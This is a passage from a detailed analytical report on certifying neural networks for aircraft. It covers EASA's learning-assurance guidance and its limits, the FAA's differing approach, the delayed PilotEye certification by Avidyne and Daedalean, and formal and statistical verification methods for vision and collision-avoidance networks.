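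The guidance is not law, and EASA warns that it gives no "warranty of fitness to obtain a final EASA approval" and that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives. In a certification project, however, the agency can refer to the guidance in a Certification Review Item, which records how an applicant will settle a question that the existing rules do not answer. An applicant who wanted to skip an objective would then probably have to justify an alternative.

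The table shows what became of the main ideas from the two reports.

| Idea in the joint reports | Treatment in the 2024 guidance |
|---|---|
| W-shaped process | Framework for developing any learned component |
| Generalization bounds | Two objectives, one before training and one after |
| A function that estimates whether a whole dataset comes from the operational distribution | One possible way to check that data are representative |
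| Checking whether small changes in the training data change the trained network | An objective on the stability of the learning algorithm |
| Retesting the converted network on the aircraft's computer | An objective; a developer who repeats the complete verification there need not analyse how the two platforms differ |
| Dealing with pruning and quantization during training | Adopted for optimizations that change the network's behaviour |
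| Graphics processors in aircraft | Left open until specific guidance exists |
| Landing system | A worked example of about 14 pages |
| Traffic system | Not among the four aircraft examples, although Cima and colleagues expected EASA to add it |

EASA says it has applied the guidelines only partially to its worked examples. The landing system is also a weak test of whether the guidelines suit other products, because EASA and Daedalean developed the underlying ideas using that system.

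In its April 2021 draft guidance, which Aviation Today (2021) quoted, EASA described the main challenge as "providing guarantees" that a network will perform adequately on new data. In the 2024 issue, EASA instead asks for "an adequate level of confidence". This wording is more accurate, since even a tight generalization bound has a small chance of failing.

The guidance also keeps two weaknesses of the studies. The first is that it can miss gaps in combinations of three operating conditions, because EASA asks developers to evaluate the network's performance across all pairs of parameters. Daedalean's plots, which showed two conditions at a time, had the same weakness. Testing pairs is practical because twelve parameters with ten intervals each have 66 pairs and 6,600 cells to fill, while the full set of combinations has a trillion.

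The other weakness concerns the test set. EASA says it should share no data points with the training and validation sets. Two images taken a sixth of a second apart are different data points, so a team could split the images from one landing approach between training and testing and still meet this condition. To object, a reviewer would have to point out that EASA also wants the data sampled independently.

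*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that EASA makes defining the operational domain central to learning assurance but offers no further guidance on how to do it, and proposes a method. The lack of guidance is a serious gap because every later step depends on that definition.

### AI levels

EASA sorts applications into levels by how much authority the system has. The last column applies these levels to possible forms of the landing system.

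| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation, and 1B, assistance in choosing decisions and actions | The person decides and acts | A pilot reads the guidance and flies the approach |
| 2A, cooperation, and 2B, collaboration | The system can select and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time | The autopilot follows the guidance, and a pilot can take over |
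| 3A, safeguarded automation | The system decides and acts, while a person monitors it remotely | An aircraft lands itself, and someone on the ground watches |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | The system decides and acts alone | An aircraft lands itself, and nobody watches |

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0 for systems that process information without interacting directly with a user or affecting a decision.

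The AI level measures how much authority a system has, while the DAL depends on how much harm its failure could do. A system with little authority can still need a high DAL. For example, a traffic display that only advises the pilot is a Level 1 application, but its failure to show an aircraft on a collision course is hazardous. EASA uses both scales to decide which of its objectives apply to a system.

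### The objective on generalization bounds

The first report's influence is clearest in EASA's objective LM-04: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." This objective belongs to learning process management, the step before training. In research slides from July 2024, EASA (2024) worded it in terms of "guarantees" and added that applicants may use them to support the safety case.

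EASA's notes on how to comply begin with the complexity bounds of Vapnik and Chervonenkis and mention compression as a way to tighten them. Citing the first report, EASA then concedes that for large models such as neural networks the bounds are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". The formula EASA prints requires fewer training images than the standard version, but with a VC dimension of one million it still requires about 730 million to guarantee a generalization gap of at most 0.1. At six images a second, collecting them would take almost 34,000 hours of flight with a runway in view.

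EASA does not rule out applicants using sharper bounds of this kind in future. For now, it points them to bounds calculated from a large test set, which Balduzzi and colleagues also recommended.

The solution does not quite fit the objective. EASA defines the generalization gap as the difference between the expected error and the error on the training data, but a test-set bound limits the difference between the expected error and the error on the test data. This matters little for the safety assessment, because either bound gives an upper limit on the expected error.

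Under a second objective, LM-14, the applicant should use the test set to verify the anticipated bounds after training. Suppose a developer predicts from theory that the expected error will exceed the training error by at most 5 percentage points. If the network then errs on 1 per cent of the training images, the predicted limit on the expected error is 6 per cent. With 10,000 independent test images, the margin of uncertainty is about 2 points, so a test error of 12 per cent would show that the prediction was wrong. A test error of 4 per cent would put the expected error below 6 per cent and confirm the prediction, but that limit would follow from the test alone, without the theory.

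If the developer uses a test-set bound from the start, there is even less to verify under LM-14. The size of such a bound depends only on the number of images and the chosen confidence, so the developer can calculate it before training, and no test result can contradict it. A reviewer would learn more by checking the bound's assumptions, such as that the images are independent.

LM-04 also sets no maximum for the gap. On its own, this favours loose bounds, since almost no test would contradict a bound that allows a gap of 95 percentage points. The safety assessment discourages loose bounds, because EASA's example of that assessment uses the bound as a safety margin. If a network errs on 1 per cent of test images and the bound allows a gap of 50 points, the developer has to plan for a network that is wrong on 51 per cent of images, which few system designs could tolerate.

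*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a paper by German Aerospace Center researchers, reads EASA's objectives more strictly. It argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy them, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a large input space. This is a reasonable reading of the objectives on stability and robustness, which require evidence across the whole operational domain, including rare and extreme cases. It is too strict for LM-04, since EASA explicitly accepts bounds obtained in testing and that objective does not require a network that is always right.

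### What the MLEAP project contributed

EASA expected better answers from Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a study by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. The study ran from May 2022 to May 2024, and the European Union paid 1.475 million euros for it. EASA set it three tasks: showing that data are complete and representative, obtaining quantifiable guarantees of generalization, and testing robustness. The study was meant to find practical means of compliance with objectives including LM-04 and LM-14.

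The researchers tried out methods on small public datasets first and then on three aviation applications.

| Application | Task of the network | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control speech | Transcribe spoken instructions despite noise and accents | At most 10 per cent of words wrong |
| Aircraft inspection | Find dents and lightning damage in photographs | 95 per cent accuracy |
| Collision avoidance for drones | Reproduce the advice stored in large tables | Behaviour similar to the original tables |

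None of these applications closely resembles the landing system. The inspection network also interprets photographs, but an error rate of 5 per cent would be acceptable there, so even a tight bound would provide little evidence about the much rarer failures that matter for landing. The collision-avoidance network imitates tables with a finite number of entries, so its developers can check it against every entry, which is impossible for all the images a camera might take.

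The MLEAP Consortium drew on more than 80 publications and identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods it tested could isolate even some of these factors. It calls all the methods "fuzzy in the information they provide" and says that experts have to interpret the results. Some methods gave useful information about tables and images, but none of those tried on speech helped.

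This result supports the doubts about Daedalean's coverage ratio. The consortium found no tool or method that could establish on its own whether the data are complete, so a single figure such as 70 per cent is not enough. It recommends using the description of the operational domain to guide data collection, then using the trained network's mistakes to find what is missing.

The consortium extended the first report's survey of generalization bounds and warned developers against misusing them. This helps applicants avoid a bad method, but they and the agency must still decide which method is sufficient. Like the joint reports, the study carries a disclaimer that it does not bind EASA.

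### What EASA excludes for now

EASA will not accept a system that keeps learning in operation, and requires applicants to confirm that their system cannot do this. The restriction follows from the rest of the approach, because a test result applies to one fixed set of weights, and a network that changed its weights in service would need a new test after every change.

The 2024 guidance mainly covers supervised learning, in which every training example is labeled with the correct answer. Daedalean trained its networks this way. EASA also includes some objectives for unsupervised learning, which works without labels, but initially accepts it only at DAL D, partly because it expects applicants to find it harder to provide generalization bounds for such systems.

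The most important restriction is on criticality. With supervised learning, EASA initially accepts no learned component containing an item at DAL A or B, and it applies equivalent limits to air traffic control software. EASA's reasons are that there is still little operational experience with the guidance and that nobody has yet worked out how to comply with several difficult objectives at the highest levels.

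Applied to Daedalean's own products, the restriction excludes three of the four uses that the studies analysed.

| System and use | Highest DAL | Within EASA's limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, advising a pilot | C | Yes |
| Landing, autonomous | A | No |
| Traffic, advising a pilot | B, if the usual link to severity applies | No |
| Traffic, autonomous | A, on the same basis | No |

The two rows for the traffic system are based on the published severity of its failures. If those rows are right, EASA's guidance would currently exclude the example that the agency chose for the second report, even if the system only assisted a pilot who was also looking out of the window.

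EASA intends to revisit the restrictions as experience grows. Experience at DAL C will help reviewers judge whether applicants can follow the guidance and whether the evidence predicts performance in service. It will do much less to show that a network is safe enough for DAL A, because a fleet would need 3 billion flight hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that such failures occur less than once in a billion hours. Lifting the restriction will therefore depend mostly on resolving EASA's second reason for it, the lack of accepted methods.

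Manufacturers have raised little objection to the restriction. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, accept the current consensus that machine learning must first prove more reliable. They are much more concerned that the European and American authorities will ask for different evidence.

### From guidance to rules

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation under rulemaking task RMT.0742. According to the task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, one aim is to respond to the section of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. The Act amended the EU's basic aviation regulation, so EASA has to reconcile a general law on artificial intelligence with its own safety rules.

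The first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy artificial intelligence, which should later allow use in further areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) says the public had three months to comment. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) says the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned to complete the task with a second proposal in 2026.

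In June 2026 the agency also released a draft third issue of its guidance, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, symbolic methods, which use explicit rules, and Level 3 applications. A landing system without a pilot needs DAL A, so to allow one the agency would have to lift its restriction on criticality as well as issue guidance for Level 3.

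A proposed amendment has no legal force until EASA or the European Commission adopts it. In its overview for the September 2026 conference, EASA listed the 2025 notice and the draft third issue among its recent work, but no second proposal or adopted rule. The roadmap's current phase runs until 2027, according to Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. More than six years after the first report, its ideas still reach applicants through guidance and agreements on individual projects.

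### The industry standard and the FAA's objection

Aviation authorities usually recognize detailed standards that industry and regulators write together, such as DO-178C for software. EUROCAE and SAE are preparing one for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it uses the W-shaped process and learning assurance, so two of the first report's main ideas would spread beyond Europe. It adds a layer for learned components between the existing system standards and the existing software and hardware standards, which stay as they are.

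The committee planned to publish the first edition in mid-2026 and to limit it to DAL C and D, because its members had not agreed on guidance for A and B. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) refers to the standard as forthcoming. EASA's main worry was that the standard might arrive too late for RMT.0742. The agency would recognize it only if it applied to air traffic management as well as aircraft, covered the whole development of a learned component, and reflected practice from many different projects.

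The FAA had a more basic concern, that the standard puts too much weight on how developers produce a network and too little on evaluating the finished one. In meetings with industry, the agency listed six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and then supply evidence. The last column of the table gives the closest result from Daedalean's landing study.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Closest result for the landing system |
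|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Errors in runway geometry |
| Behaviour | The outputs inside and outside the operational domain | Tests of the out-of-distribution detector |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | Guaranteed ranges for the mean error |
| Confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 99.99999 per cent, for an assumed test set |
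| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Effect of blurring parts of the image |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Coverage ratio of 70 per cent |

The FAA is right that a well-documented process does not make a network accurate. Its approach also gives applicants a clearer target, because a requirement for the expected error has to include a number, whereas LM-04 requires a bound without specifying how small it must be.

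However, a reviewer cannot evaluate a finished network without knowing how its developers made it. Only the development records can show whether they kept the test set unused during development, and a good test score means much less if they did not. EASA's guidance also includes direct measurements, namely results on the test set before and after the developers move the network to the aircraft's computer. The two authorities differ more in emphasis than in the evidence they need.

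As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize it, the FAA's list also has gaps. It includes data completeness but not representativeness. It defines unintended behaviour as the output for inputs outside the operational domain, so a landing system that tracks a river in clear daylight would not count as behaving unintentionally if the aircraft is within the stated limits.

The FAA also works in a different order from EASA, which wrote its general objectives first. The FAA starts with individual low-criticality applications, agrees with each applicant on acceptable evidence, and intends to write general guidance from that experience. Like EASA, it wants to begin with networks that no longer change once in service.

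Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that a manufacturer who wants to sell in both markets will have to go through certification twice, and that the cost could rule out machine learning. They propose joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which EASA and the FAA can accept each other's findings. Much of the expensive work would be useful for both certifications. A large, independent test set recorded over many runways would let a manufacturer calculate both the bound that EASA asks for and the expected error that the FAA asks for. Daedalean had not collected such a test set when it wrote the FAA report.

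## Attempts to certify neural networks in aircraft since the reports

In December 2021, a month after the date on the FAA report, the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne asked the FAA to approve PilotEye, a product based on Daedalean's traffic detection system. *Daedalean PilotEye*, a late 2025 profile by the American pilots' association AOPA, quotes Bas Gouverneur, who became Daedalean's chief executive in 2024, as saying that nobody had begun a practical test of the new certification concepts before this project. Five years after the application, neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have approved PilotEye or any other safety-critical learned component for aircraft. The clearest success so far is an agreement between the FAA and Collins Aerospace on the evidence for a much simpler network.

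### What Avidyne applied for

Avidyne announced its partnership with Daedalean in July 2021 (Avidyne, 2021). Daedalean contributed the neural network software and its certification method, and Avidyne contributed its experience in designing, manufacturing and certifying hardware. Their system, PilotEye, has three cameras, one facing forward and one on each side. The cameras are meant to find gliders, drones and other aircraft that do not broadcast their position, and the pilot can zoom in on each aircraft on a tablet.

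Aerospace Testing International gives the range as two miles for a Cessna 172 and a few hundred yards for a small drone. At two miles, pilots flying towards each other at 120 knots each have about 26 seconds before they meet. The figure is useful because the operating limits in the second report included no such distance, but it does not give the detection rate. The system could find nine in ten Cessnas at two miles, or 999 in 1,000.

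Avidyne applied for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing type of aircraft. The application covered a long list of aircraft models. Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* describes the FAA as leading the project, with EASA validating the results at the same time.

According to its web page *Robust & Safe*, Daedalean planned to get DAL C approval for both traffic detection and landing guidance in 2023. In 2024 it planned to raise the landing system to DAL B, so that the system could land an aircraft by itself in an emergency. The page mentions an application only for traffic detection, so the landing system, whose errors Daedalean had published, was not the first to go before the authorities.

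The published safety assessments imply DAL B for traffic detection and DAL A for automatic landing, but the targets are one level lower, at DAL C and DAL B. The FAA's looser limits for small aeroplanes may explain the choice of DAL C for traffic detection, except on commuter aeroplanes. Pilots seldom need an emergency landing system, which might justify DAL B for it. EASA's guidance excluded DAL B in 2024, the year Daedalean had planned to reach it.

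### The conditions of April 2022

According to Daedalean, the FAA responded in April 2022 with an issue paper and EASA with a Certification Review Item, the European equivalent. In an issue paper, the FAA sets out its own position and the applicant's, and eventually records what they agreed. An issue paper can therefore exist long before there is an agreement, and Daedalean did not state how far this one had progressed.

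EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, dated 19 April 2022, is a special condition, an extra requirement for a design with features that the ordinary rules do not cover. EASA wrote that it had received a proposal to include a neural network "in the frame of recent certification projects". EASA did not name the applicant, but the date and the document's reference to the rules for small aeroplanes fit PilotEye.

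In one sentence, the special condition requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in EASA's first guidance, which was then four months old, and to plan the development accordingly. Because a special condition is binding, unlike the guidance, learning assurance became an obligation for at least one project. EASA justified the condition on the grounds that existing rules did not adequately cover explainability and the ethical assessment of the system. It did not list learning assurance among the gaps. The condition sets no maximum error rate.

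### Four years of postponed dates

In July 2022, Avidyne expected to have its certificate in 2023, according to AIN's *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (2022). Its chief executive, Dan Schwinn, told AIN that both agencies were supporting the company well. The expected date later moved to the end of 2024 or early 2025, according to Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*. Gouverneur told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the company was aiming for the end of 2025.

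AOPA reported that by then PilotEye had passed two of four audits and that the third was due to begin in summer 2025. These audits, called stages of involvement, usually cover the plans, the development work, the verification and the finished product, in that order. If the authorities divided the audits this way, they had reviewed how the companies intended to build and test the network, but had not finished reviewing the test results. Most of the evidence about generalization belongs to the third audit. The first two audits had taken three and a half years, and Gouverneur planned on about six months for the rest.

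Daedalean was also still gathering data. Gouverneur told Scerri that the company had divided the world into regions and was flying an aeroplane and a helicopter over Europe and the United States, from deserts to mountains. The landing study lacked such a broad collection, though the company has not said how many flights or encounters with other aircraft this one contains. Gouverneur also said that each camera still works well with insects or dust on part of the lens, but he gave no error rate.

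### The sale to Destinus

Destinus bought Daedalean before Daedalean had a certificate. It announced on 5 August 2025 that it had signed a binding agreement to buy the company for 180 million Swiss francs in cash and shares (Destinus, 2025), and on 5 January 2026 that the purchase was complete (Destinus, 2026). Warwick reports in *Uncrewed Startup Destinus To Buy AI Avionics Developer Daedalean* that Destinus started in 2021 as a developer of hypersonic aircraft and then turned to uncrewed aircraft for military and civil customers. Its products include cruise missiles and interceptors for shooting down drones.

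The new owner says Daedalean's staff will continue to work on civil aviation, including pilot assistance. But most of the uses it lists for the technology are military, such as navigation where satellite signals are jammed, guidance for interceptors and missiles, and coordination of swarms. Gouverneur became Chief Military Program Officer. The announcement contains no date for PilotEye's approval.

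Destinus describes Daedalean's technologies as "certified" in the standard company profile at the end of its announcement, but names no certificate there. A few months earlier, AOPA had written that no safety-critical AI was certified in civil aviation. The word is probably loose marketing, since the first such approval would have merited its own announcement.

Military work does not need a civil certificate, and Gouverneur called these markets "excellent proving grounds" in his interview with Scerri. Flights on military drones can expose faults in the cameras, computers and software, but they are much weaker evidence for a civil certificate, because an interceptor flies at different speeds and heights from a private aircraft and detects different objects.

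### Collins Aerospace's cruise altitude function

Collins Aerospace started with an easier case, its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude for an aircraft to fly at. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The function only gives advice, and Collins chose it as a low-risk trial at DAL D.

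Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how the company proceeded. It first sent the FAA a white paper with three kinds of information:

- the design of the network, its purpose and the conditions in which it is meant to operate
- the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the tools and settings used in training
- test results for accuracy and reliability, compared with the requirements

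The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded this in an approved issue paper, number SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The network is a small part of a larger piece of software, but its assurance level was not lowered for that reason.

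These are largely the same kinds of evidence that EASA and Daedalean proposed, so the FAA has accepted the general approach for at least one network. It approved a means of compliance, which is a way to show that the rules are met. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project shows machine learning "can be certified under existing processes". That goes a little too far, because they do not report that the FAA has approved equipment containing the function.

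The Collins network's main technical advantage over PilotEye is that the old algorithm gives the correct answer for any flight conditions, so Collins can produce as many labelled examples as it wants, including examples of rare conditions. A computer can also draw test cases at random, so they are independent of one another, unlike successive camera images. Suppose the network gives one recommendation per flight hour and is allowed one error per 1,000 hours. About 3,000 random cases without an error would show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, provided that Collins draws them in the proportions that occur in service. Running these cases would take very little time, whereas PilotEye would need 3,000 separate encounters with other aircraft.

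| | Recommended Cruise Level | PilotEye |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Suggest an altitude | Find other aircraft in camera images |
| Source of correct answers | A conventional algorithm | Labelled recordings of flights |
| Cost of another independent test case | One calculation | Another encounter in the air |
| Likely effect of a wrong output | The aircraft burns more fuel | The pilot may not notice a threat |
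| Assurance level | D | C (planned) |
| Last known status | FAA approved the means of compliance | Two of four audits passed in 2025 |

The operating conditions are also easier to define. An altitude calculation depends on quantities such as weight and temperature, which have known limits, and ordinary software can reject a value outside them. Developers don't have to check whether the network has learned to recognize the time of day or a particular airfield. The Collins agreement therefore does not address the hardest questions in the EASA–Daedalean reports, which are whether a set of images covers the operational domain and whether a monitor can detect an unfamiliar image.

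### The approvals expected by the end of 2025

Other companies besides Daedalean and Avidyne sought approval in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that EASA was already applying its guidance to projects from several aircraft manufacturers and equipment suppliers, and that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of the year.

Those approvals do not seem to have been granted, at least not publicly. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, covered EASA's September 2026 conference on artificial intelligence in Cologne for AVweb. He reports that EASA had yet to answer the public comments on its proposed rules, and mentions no approved system on board an aircraft. EASA had chosen ten finalists from 50 AI projects submitted for an award, including an assistant that helps crews compare options, a program that analyses safety reports and a tool for engineers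 who prepare certification documents. The developer of the crew assistant stressed that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

In the United States, the FAA sponsored the runway alignment study by Paul and colleagues, which appeared in July 2026, but no one is known to have applied to certify such a system.

No company has announced an approved safety-critical neural network, which is fairly good evidence that none has been approved, because the first company to have one would have strong reason to advertise it. An approval could still have gone unnoticed, since authorities do not publish most of the documents from a certification project and a manufacturer might not mention a neural network in a minor function. Schwinn told Aerospace Testing International that neural networks had already analysed engine data, though never for a critical task in real time.

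### Possible reasons for the delay

It is hard to tell from outside whether a certification is late because the network is not accurate enough, the company is short of money, or the authority is short of staff. In each case, the expected date passes and the applicant announces a new one. Still, the order of events makes some explanations less likely than others.

The sale to Destinus cannot have caused the original delay, because the planned approval was already about two years late when the companies signed the agreement, but it could well explain delays since then. Parts shortages are also an incomplete explanation. AIN reported that they held up a conventional Avidyne product in 2022, when the company had to find new suppliers and in some cases redesign its hardware and software. But *Avidyne Gets FAA Nod for Vantage 12 Cirrus Retrofit* (Reed, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the company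 had obtained FAA approval for a conventional cockpit display that fits more than 4,000 aircraft, so it could still get products certified.

The lack of final European rules is not a sufficient reason either, since EASA had set conditions for individual projects by April 2022. But EASA and the FAA were still working out what evidence of compliance to accept while they reviewed the product. Gouverneur told AOPA that each was watching the other's progress to stay aligned. This coordination makes a later approval more useful but probably slows the first one.

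The cost of certification may matter more than the companies admit. Hughes (2023) reported in *Avionics News* that Daedalean expected about a hundred installations a year. If certification cost 10 million dollars, to be recovered within ten years, each unit would have to bring in 10,000 dollars for certification alone. Every additional region or season in the test data raises the cost, while the number of private aircraft stays the same. A defence customer who does not require the certificate is then an attractive alternative, even if the network works well.

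If none of the other European applicants obtained an approval by the expected date, a shared cause is more likely than a problem at Daedalean alone. Reviews may be slow, the evidence may be difficult to produce, or applicants may be too optimistic about when they will be approved. The audit findings, particularly any objections to the test data in the third audit, would help to separate these causes, but neither the authorities nor the companies have published them.

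## Exhaustive checking, formal verification and structured arguments as alternative evidence

Even a tight generalization bound gives no guarantee for any particular image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* notes that DO-178C treats testing as only one part of verification, because tests cannot show the absence of errors. Other researchers have tried to check every possible input, prove properties for whole sets of inputs, design statistical tests around the network, or build a safety argument from several kinds of evidence.

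### Checking every input

ACAS X, the planned successor to today's collision-avoidance system, chooses its advice from large tables. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center replaced the tables of two simplified, open-source versions with neural networks. One version advises turns and the other advises climbs and descents. They proceeded as follows:

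1. They took every grid point in the table. For turns, each network covers 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings, or 53,792 points.
2. They trained the networks on all of these points.
3. They ran the networks on every point and compared the advice with the table.
4. They stored each point with wrong advice in a small correction table, together with the right advice.

In flight, the software rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point, looks for that point in the correction table, and uses the network only if the point is not there. The researchers call this combination a Safety Net.

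| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The generalization gap is zero because the researchers have checked every input the network can receive. After the corrections, the loss is zero at every grid point, so the expected error is zero however often each situation occurs. The developers therefore need neither a confidence level nor representative data.

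The guarantee does not cover the rounding. Bearings on the grid are 9 degrees apart, so when an aircraft is 40,000 feet away, rounding can shift its assumed position sideways by about 3,100 feet. Unlike the original tables, the Safety Net does not interpolate between grid points. An earlier version by Damour and colleagues proved agreement throughout small boxes instead of at single points, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

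The memory savings are also less impressive than they look, because the 4 GiB table belongs to a much larger system. A plain array that stores the best advice at each grid point in one byte would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the corresponding Safety Net in each case. The networks may save memory for the full ACAS X, whose tables have far more points.

Exhaustive checking is impossible for camera images. A 512-by-512 colour tile in the traffic detection system consists of 786,432 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible tiles has about 1.9 million digits. Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions. Exhaustive checking would also require a table of correct answers to compare the outputs with, and no such table exists.

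A grid over operating conditions would be much smaller, but a condition such as "1 nautical mile away, low sun" corresponds to many possible images, and a network could be right on one and wrong on another.

### Proving a property for a whole set of images

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs without running the network on each. The developers define a set of inputs and a property of the output, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for the whole set. One common method calculates bounds on each neuron's output, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1, and the program uses this range as an input to the next layer.

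If the final range lies entirely above the threshold for reporting a runway, the network will report the runway for every image in the set. If the range includes the threshold, this method can't show whether the network could miss the runway, because the calculated ranges are often wider than the range of outputs that can occur.

In collision avoidance, the set of inputs is easy to define. For example, "the other aircraft is between 1,000 and 2,000 feet away" simply limits one input to a range. In 2017 the solver Reluplex checked ten safety properties of early ACAS X networks, although its computing time grows exponentially with network size.

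The condition "the image contains a runway" is much harder to express as limits on pixel values, because a bright pixel can belong to a runway marking, a roof or a cloud. A rule that exactly specified which images contain a runway would itself be a runway detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

Researchers therefore start from a photograph that shows a runway and try to prove the property for similar images. They usually let each pixel change by at most a small amount ε. This covers slight noise and changes in brightness, but not a small turn of the aircraft. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turn of 1 degree shifts the centre of the image by about 17 pixels. A pixel that showed dark asphalt (brightness 0.2) may then show a white marking (brightness 0.9). To include this image, ε has to be at least 0.7, but the set of allowed images then also contains some from which the runway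 has disappeared, so no useful detector could report a runway in all of them.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), who work for the aircraft developer Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, instead define the set by the camera's movement. Their method, described in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, uses homographies, the formulas that relate two views of the same flat surface.

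1. For each pixel in the new view, the homography gives the corresponding place in the original photograph.
2. The brightness of that pixel becomes a function of the camera's movement, such as a turn of between 0 and 10 degrees.
3. The software encloses this function between straight-line bounds, which it first fits to a finite number of sample points.
4. It then calculates how far the function could cross the bounds between the sample points, and moves the bounds outwards by that amount.
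5. A verification program carries the bounds through the network.

The fourth step needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast a function can change. If the function crosses a bound by J₀ at one sample point and J₁ at another, a distance d away, the largest possible crossing between them is:

(J₀ + J₁) / 2 + L · d / 2

For example, if J₀ is 0.01, J₁ is 0.03, the distance d between the points is half a degree and L is 0.1 per degree, the limit is 0.045. Adding sample points reduces d and tightens the limit.

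Durand and colleagues report computing times up to 89 per cent shorter and bounds 7 per cent tighter than with an earlier method. They found that networks from a standard verification benchmark were systematically vulnerable to camera motion, and that a network that decides whether a runway is visible had practical vulnerabilities.

The method therefore works on camera images, but each proof starts from one photograph and covers only that runway in that light. To cover changes in the camera's position, the method also assumes that the scene is flat and that nothing moves in front of anything else, which is closer to true for the runway than for the trees and hills around it.

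Deciding whether a runway is visible is also simpler than the task of Daedalean's runway extractor, which has to output six accurate numbers. Kouvaros and colleagues have verified networks that locate key points for estimating an aircraft's position, according to *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on runway image datasets. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) addresses joint specifications, which set limits for several key points together. Joint limits matter for landing because shifting all four runway corners equally hardly changes the computed distance, while moving them apart makes the runway seem closer.

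### Using proofs to tighten a statistical bound

The combination of proofs and tests that Walker and Lomuscio propose could tighten a bound much further if all the test images came from outside the verified region. If a share p of the images in operation falls inside that region, all errors come from the rest:

expected error = (1 − p) × error rate outside the region

If p is 0.9, the gap falls to a tenth of its usual size, which is 0.0019 for 10,000 test images and a δ of 0.001. Ordinary testing would take a hundred times as many images to reach the same gap. Walker and Lomuscio's formula reduces the gap much less, because it assumes that the test images come from both inside and outside the region.

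The result requires the verified region to be independent of the test images, so developers would have to build it around other images. They could estimate p by collecting unlabelled images and counting how many fall inside the region.

For a landing camera, that count would probably be close to zero. Two photographs of the same runway from different flights differ in nearly every pixel because of noise, light and position, usually by more than the ε for which a proof succeeds. When p is zero, the bound is the same as without any proofs. Regions based on camera movement include more realistic views, but they keep the light and weather of the original photograph.

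### Statistical tests designed around the network

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues at the University of Bremen developed a statistical test for a camera system that detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. They worked in an Airbus-led project and expect to transfer the results to automatic taxiing, take-off and landing.

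They first calculated the size of a simple test. If the detector is wrong on about 4 per cent of n test images, the margin that gives 99.9 per cent confidence is roughly:

margin = 1 / (2n) + 3.09 × √( 0.04 × 0.96 / n )

Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points requires 367,702 images, or about 3.5 million using Hoeffding's inequality. The smaller number relies on a normal approximation, which is reasonable for a sample of this size if the images are independent.

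Peleska and colleagues' design can accept an error rate of 4 per cent because the train stops unless all three subsystems agree that the track is clear. If each subsystem missed 4 per cent of obstacles independently, all three would miss 0.0064 per cent. With two channels in each subsystem, they calculate a hazard rate below one per 10 million hours at speeds of up to 120 km/h. An aircraft on approach cannot simply stop, and fog can obscure the view of several cameras at once, so their errors may not be independent.

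They think the crucial problem with the simple test is whether the images are independent. A tester may choose a cow, a car and a fallen tree as three different cases, but the network may process two of them in much the same way. The test would then cover less of the network's behaviour than the tester believes.

Their second method groups images by how the network treats them. Two images belong to the same class if a series of gradual blends leads from one to the other without changing the network's answer. The estimated risk has two parts:

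risk = probability of known classes with missed obstacles + probability of classes not yet found

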